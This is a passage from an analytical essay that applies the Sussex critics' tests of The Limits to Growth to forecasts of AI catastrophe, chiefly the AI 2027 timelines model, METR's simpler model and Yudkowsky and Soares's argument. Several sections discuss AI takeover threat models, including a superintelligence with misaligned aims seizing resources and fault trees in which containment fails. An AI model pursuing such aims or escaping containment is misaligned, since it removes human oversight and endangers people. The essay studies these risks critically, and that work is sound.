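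In 2025 the Sussex researchers Adrian Smith and Adrian Ely wrote that their predecessors' optimism "has not aged well", but they also pointed out that it was conditional. A Centre of Innovation Research seminar abstract, *From limits to growth to post growth*, summarises their argument that the early critics' hopes depended on a radical restructuring of the world economy, including a global redistribution of technological capabilities. That restructuring never happened, and policymakers kept their faith in technology while ignoring the condition. This is a fair defence of the team's politics, but it does not justify the forecast for fusion, which was a technical judgement.

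MacNeil is harsher, arguing that the Sussex team demanded precise data from the MIT team but put its faith in vague future inventions, an attitude he calls "toxic techno-economic positivity". He believes both habits passed into the study of innovation and government policy. He writes openly from a post-growth position and says his ecological values motivated the work.

The Sussex critics did apply a double standard. Cole and Curnow called links between pollution and farming arbitrary for lack of evidence, while their colleagues thought it reasonable to expect cheap fusion. MacNeil's claim about lasting influence is harder to establish, because he relies on published texts and other scholars trace the link between innovation and growth to a revival of Joseph Schumpeter's economics in the 1980s. The word "toxic" is also unfair to Freeman, who took the danger of running into the limits seriously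 enough to recommend research and development as an "insurance policy" against it.

### Where the critics were right

The record on resources favours the Sussex team. Turner found more fuel left in 2000 than the standard run allows, even on his low estimate, and Heath and colleagues found the same well into the 2010s. In the 2020 thesis, both of the best-fitting scenarios assume at least twice the original stock. In the recalibration, depletion still causes the coming collapse, but Guliyeva and colleagues place the recalibrated path between business as usual and the scenario with doubled resources, which also implies that the first estimate was low. This does not refute the MIT team's larger argument, because the team had already run the model with doubled resources in 1972 and found that pollution ended growth instead.

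Later data partly supported the critics on adaptation. Guliyeva and colleagues summarise a 2015 study that recalibrated World3 with data from 1995 to 2012. It found that services had grown much faster than the model predicted, and that farmers had produced more food with less damage to the land. Both changes eased pressures that are dangerous in the model. But industry had been less productive than predicted.

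The MIT team also changed its model. Turner explains that from the 1992 update onwards, users no longer had to switch on a new technology themselves, because it could respond automatically whenever conditions in the model missed a target, such as an acceptable level of pollution. The team had tried this in its 1974 technical report but left it out of the popular book. In the 2004 version, the comprehensive technology scenario ends in a moderate decline instead of a collapse. The technology's rising cost, which the MIT team had accused its Sussex critics of ignoring, causes the decline.

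## Applying the tests to arguments that AI will cause catastrophe

Several writers have compared warnings about AI with *The Limits to Growth*, some to praise the warnings and others to dismiss them. *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material*, which came out of a project on how to prepare for AI, found the 1972 book more careful than its reputation suggests. It likened the MIT team to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, because both feared a new kind of threat that could arrive with little notice. Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, also places "AI doomers" in a serious tradition that includes the book. But Ben Landau-Taylor, in the 2026 Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, thinks both the book and the warnings about AI leap from showing that a catastrophe is possible to claiming that it will happen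 soon.

None of these writers uses *Models of Doom*. eoinaldo's 2026 essay, *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, returns to the Sussex book, but it is about degrowth and zero-Covid policies. The application below appears to be the first to use the Sussex tests on a forecast about AI, although critics of AI forecasts have raised several of the same objections independently.

### What the AI 2027 model forecasts

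The model behind *AI 2027* is the closest counterpart to World3. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpasses people. In one of its two endings, AI exterminates humanity. Like *The Limits to Growth*, *AI 2027* combined a vivid story with a technical model and reached a huge audience. Unlike the MIT team, the forecasters released their code with the story, so critics could rerun the model at once.

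The timelines model forecasts only when a "superhuman coder" will exist, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It does not address whether such an AI would be dangerous, so discrediting or confirming the date would not show whether AI is safe or will kill anyone.

The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend in time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, here 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes, then estimated how quickly it doubles and what horizon a superhuman coder would need.

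### Checking the data

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The time horizons came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and titotal thought 11 data points were far too few for a model with at least six parameters. The forecasters had also entered the starting horizon as exactly 15 minutes, although METR's graph showed a margin of error. They disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, which Eli Lifland put at 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half.

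The forecasters preferred their second method, which was supposed to begin with the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores. But titotal found that the code never used this curve and each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges. It is legitimate to use expert judgement when data are scarce, but the forecasters should have made clear in the write-up that the dates came from judgement.

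### Changing the shape of the curve

The forecasters gave a probability of about 40 to 45 percent to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. In the original model, the 10 percent was a fixed number with no margin of error. A small calculation shows why this matters. It is an illustration, not a run of the full model, which also lets AI speed up research. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, then

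time for *n* doublings = *T* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the results are as follows.

| How the doubling time changes | 20 doublings | 56 doublings | Infinitely many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It stays at 4.5 months | 90 months | 252 months | Never |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time | 58 months | 85 months | 90 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 40 months | 45 months | 45 months |

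Twenty doublings turn 15 minutes into more than a century of full-time work. The next column adds 36 doublings, so that AI starts from a horizon of about 13 billionths of a second instead. This absurd change delays the result by 13 and a half years if the doubling time is constant, but by only about five months if each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last. The assumption that doublings shrink therefore fixes the date almost regardless of the starting point. According to titotal, a Reddit user tried much the same thing on the real code. With a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

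The forecasters defended the curve's shape in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that an AI more capable than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that a curve can only reach infinity in finite time if its doublings get shorter. They also argued that very long tasks mostly require the same skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that masters these should advance quickly from one length to the next. These are reasons to expect a speed-up at some point, but they do not show that it has already begun at 15 minutes or that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, and the forecast date depends on both.

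The forecasters later allowed the 10 percent to vary, but the problem remained. In December 2025 they released a new version, the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing the parameter that controls how doublings shrink can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

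### Testing the model against the past

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was already about 66 percent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made it only 3 to 30 percent faster. This was a fairer use of backcasting than the Sussex run that produced an impossible population for 1880, because it compared the model with a forecaster's own estimate for recent years. It also found a real error. The forecasters attributed the mismatch largely to a bug, and fixing it delayed the median arrival date by nine months. They admitted that they had not tried the backward run before publishing.

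The forecasters dealt with all the faults that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found. Lifland's median in the time-horizon method then moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. The forecasters called this a normal correction and paid each critic $500. It was a large correction to a forecast that had already attracted close to a million visitors, but a 30 percent chance is still too high to ignore.

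Even a good fit to past data would not have settled the matter. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched it almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data. As with World3, past data cannot show which forecast is right when the competing curves have not yet diverged.

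### Omissions and motives

titotal listed several influences that the model leaves out, including regulation, total investment and the supply of training data. Kwa's simpler model has the same kind of gap. Kwa thinks that any reasonable model will put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036, provided that progress does not stall and nobody slows it on purpose. Such forecasts are conditional on nobody changing course, like World3's standard run, and readers tend to forget the condition.

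Critics have also questioned the motives behind AI warnings. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls existential risk an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, complains that such stories help AI companies raise money by making their technology seem unstoppable. The forecast could still be right even if both complaints are true. It is more useful to check whether all the assumptions shift the predicted date in the same direction. Kwa deliberately chose three assumptions that delay automation, including a rule that AI never does all the research, and identified one that brings it forward.

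The two sides also disagree about how to use a weak model. titotal objects to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". The forecasters reply that people would otherwise rely on "vibes" alone, and that adding a model is better. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that being caught unprepared could be worse than preparing too early. That is a good reason to make plans that would also be sensible if AI arrives late, but a poor reason to give up something valuable because of one forecast date.

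### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The forecasters expect AI to help build better AI, which then helps even more. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much AI research AI can already do. In the METR note, Kwa guesses that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026. If people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do, they get between 1.33 and 2 times as much done. Overall progress would speed up by less, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

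Data from before 2025 can hardly test the loop, because AI did very little of the research then. Kwa suggests collecting new evidence from randomised trials that compare researchers working with and without AI, records of coding agents at work, and AI companies' own staff. Staff opinions are the weakest evidence, since people can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them. A single high figure would show only that AI already helps. Repeating the trials as models improve would show whether the loop is getting stronger, as the forecasts assume.

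### Thorstad's objections to explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the loop can produce the growth that many warnings assume, with self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that work nobody can speed up becomes a bottleneck, and that computer hardware faces physical limits. He also points out that even exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvements in performance.

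Kwa's model gives a partial reply, because it includes versions of all these objections and still forecasts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research by about 2032. Its main equation is

growth in *S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

Here *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does 99 percent of the tasks, the same human labour has the effect of 100 times as much. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β is 0.5 and software has become 1,000 times as efficient, each further 1 percent improvement takes about 32 times as much research as it did at the start. The model also assumes that computing power grows more slowly after 2029. Each time effective computing power (*C* × *S*) doubles, the share of automated tasks rises, but by smaller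 amounts as it nears 100 percent.

The equation also shows that the feedback loop matters less than it seems. In Kwa's ranges, the exponent on labour, α, is about 0.1 to 0.35, so making human labour 100 times as productive multiplies research output by only 1.6 to 5. Growth in computing power contributes more. A critic who proved that AI hardly speeds up research would weaken the forecast, but to refute it would also have to show that growth in computing power will slow.

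Kwa describes the model's parameters as "basically educated guesses", drawn partly from other AI timelines models, so its agreement with the AI Futures Model is not independent confirmation. Automating research also would not establish the vast superhuman intelligence that Thorstad doubts, since AI could take over most research within a decade without reaching it.

### An argument made in words

Many arguments for AI catastrophe have no equations to rerun. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Companies train AI instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so nobody decides exactly what aims it will have. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would take the resources people need, and that people could not stop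 it or try again.

The test of the data becomes a test of the evidence for each link in the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on an analogy with evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, yet people now enjoy sweeteners without calories. This shows that a selection process can produce aims that differ from what it selected for. But AI developers can inspect and retrain their systems, and evolution could not. The strength of the analogy therefore depends on whether developers can find a bad aim before the system is too powerful to correct.

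In place of the sensitivity test, a critic can also deny one premise at a time and check whether the conclusion still follows. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) makes this easier with a fault tree, a diagram of the events and conditions that must combine to cause a disaster. The tree can guide action even without probabilities. For example, if a catastrophe requires both harmful aims and a failure to contain the AI, reliable containment prevents it even when the AI's aims are harmful.

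Definitions need the same care as structure. internetofbugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes superintelligence both as better than every human at almost every mental task and as smarter than humanity collectively. The title is abusive, but the objection is good. An AI that beats each person separately might still lose to billions of people working together. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that many fast copies of such an AI would also work together, but that extra premise needs its own evidence.

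Comparing the argument with the past is much harder, because nobody has built a superintelligence. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) warns that even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if it is real. So critics cannot reasonably demand a full test before anyone takes precautions. But people who warn of catastrophe should say which results from weaker systems would make them less confident.

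Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) similarly asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit to being wrong. Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates. A deadline would be fair for a claim that doom is near, but the book's main claim is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, and years without one do not test that claim.

### Where the comparison with World3 fails

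In the Sussex reruns, adding technical progress prevented the collapse. Adding it to a model that predicts an AI catastrophe could bring the catastrophe closer, because more capable AI may be the hazard. A critic has to separate progress in capability from progress in safety, and cannot assume that one brings the other. Some research advances both, though, such as work on making AI follow instructions more reliably, which also makes it more useful.

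*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an economic model in which people spend more on "safety goods" as they notice the growing danger, and the risk of extinction rises and then falls. This resembles the adaptation that the Sussex team found missing from World3. But poor coordination can prevent this adaptation, for example if each company fears that a rival will not slow down. People also have to survive the dangerous period. A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 26 percent over 30 years, even if it disappears afterwards.

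Time may be much shorter too. World3's delays last decades, but in Kwa's model AI would go from doing half of AI research to doing 99 percent in roughly three to seven and a half years if software and computing power kept improving at their early-2026 rates. Governments might need most of that time to agree on a rule and enforce it. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so it should be easier to regulate than the pollution from every farm and factory in the world.

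### Scoring both sides

A warning can also change what happens. In *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*, Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues give the example of coronavirus scenarios that led governments to impose quarantines, which kept the scenarios from coming true. Likewise, if a predicted AI catastrophe never happens, the warning might have been wrong, or people might have acted on it. Forecasters can reduce the ambiguity by stating in advance which policies they assume.

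Forecasters should also keep the event they are forecasting the same. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. The group revises in both directions, which is a good sign. However, an Automated Coder, defined as an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, is not the same as the original superhuman coder, so the change in dates since 2025 is not a simple record of success or failure.

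Sceptics' claims deserve equally strict tests, since the Sussex critics also made confident forecasts that failed. Landau-Taylor cites a century of failed predictions of apocalypse to urge caution about the next one. That record is relevant to claims about famines or ruined cities, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. In November 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* described generative models as "narrow". That is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate that AI could do at least a quarter of the tasks in AI research by January 2026, though the estimate is a guess.

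Marcus estimated the chance of the *AI 2027* scenario by supposing that it required eight developments, each with a 5 percent chance, and multiplying these chances to get about 1 in 26 billion. He presented the 5 percent as generous and assumed for simplicity that the developments were independent. But AI that is good at research would make several of the later developments more likely. If the first has a 5 percent chance and each later one has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is about 1 percent, roughly 270 million times Marcus's figure.

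Marcus also made two forecasts about AI agents in 2025. He saw only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of that year, and he thought such agents would most likely remain "just a demo, still being debugged" for years. Kwa's estimate, if it is roughly right, counts against the second forecast, because agents that do a quarter of someone's work are more than a demo. It does not settle the first, since an agent can do many research tasks and still make too many mistakes to work unsupervised. Marcus did not say how reliable an agent would have to be, so he and the forecasters could both claim to be right about the same agents.
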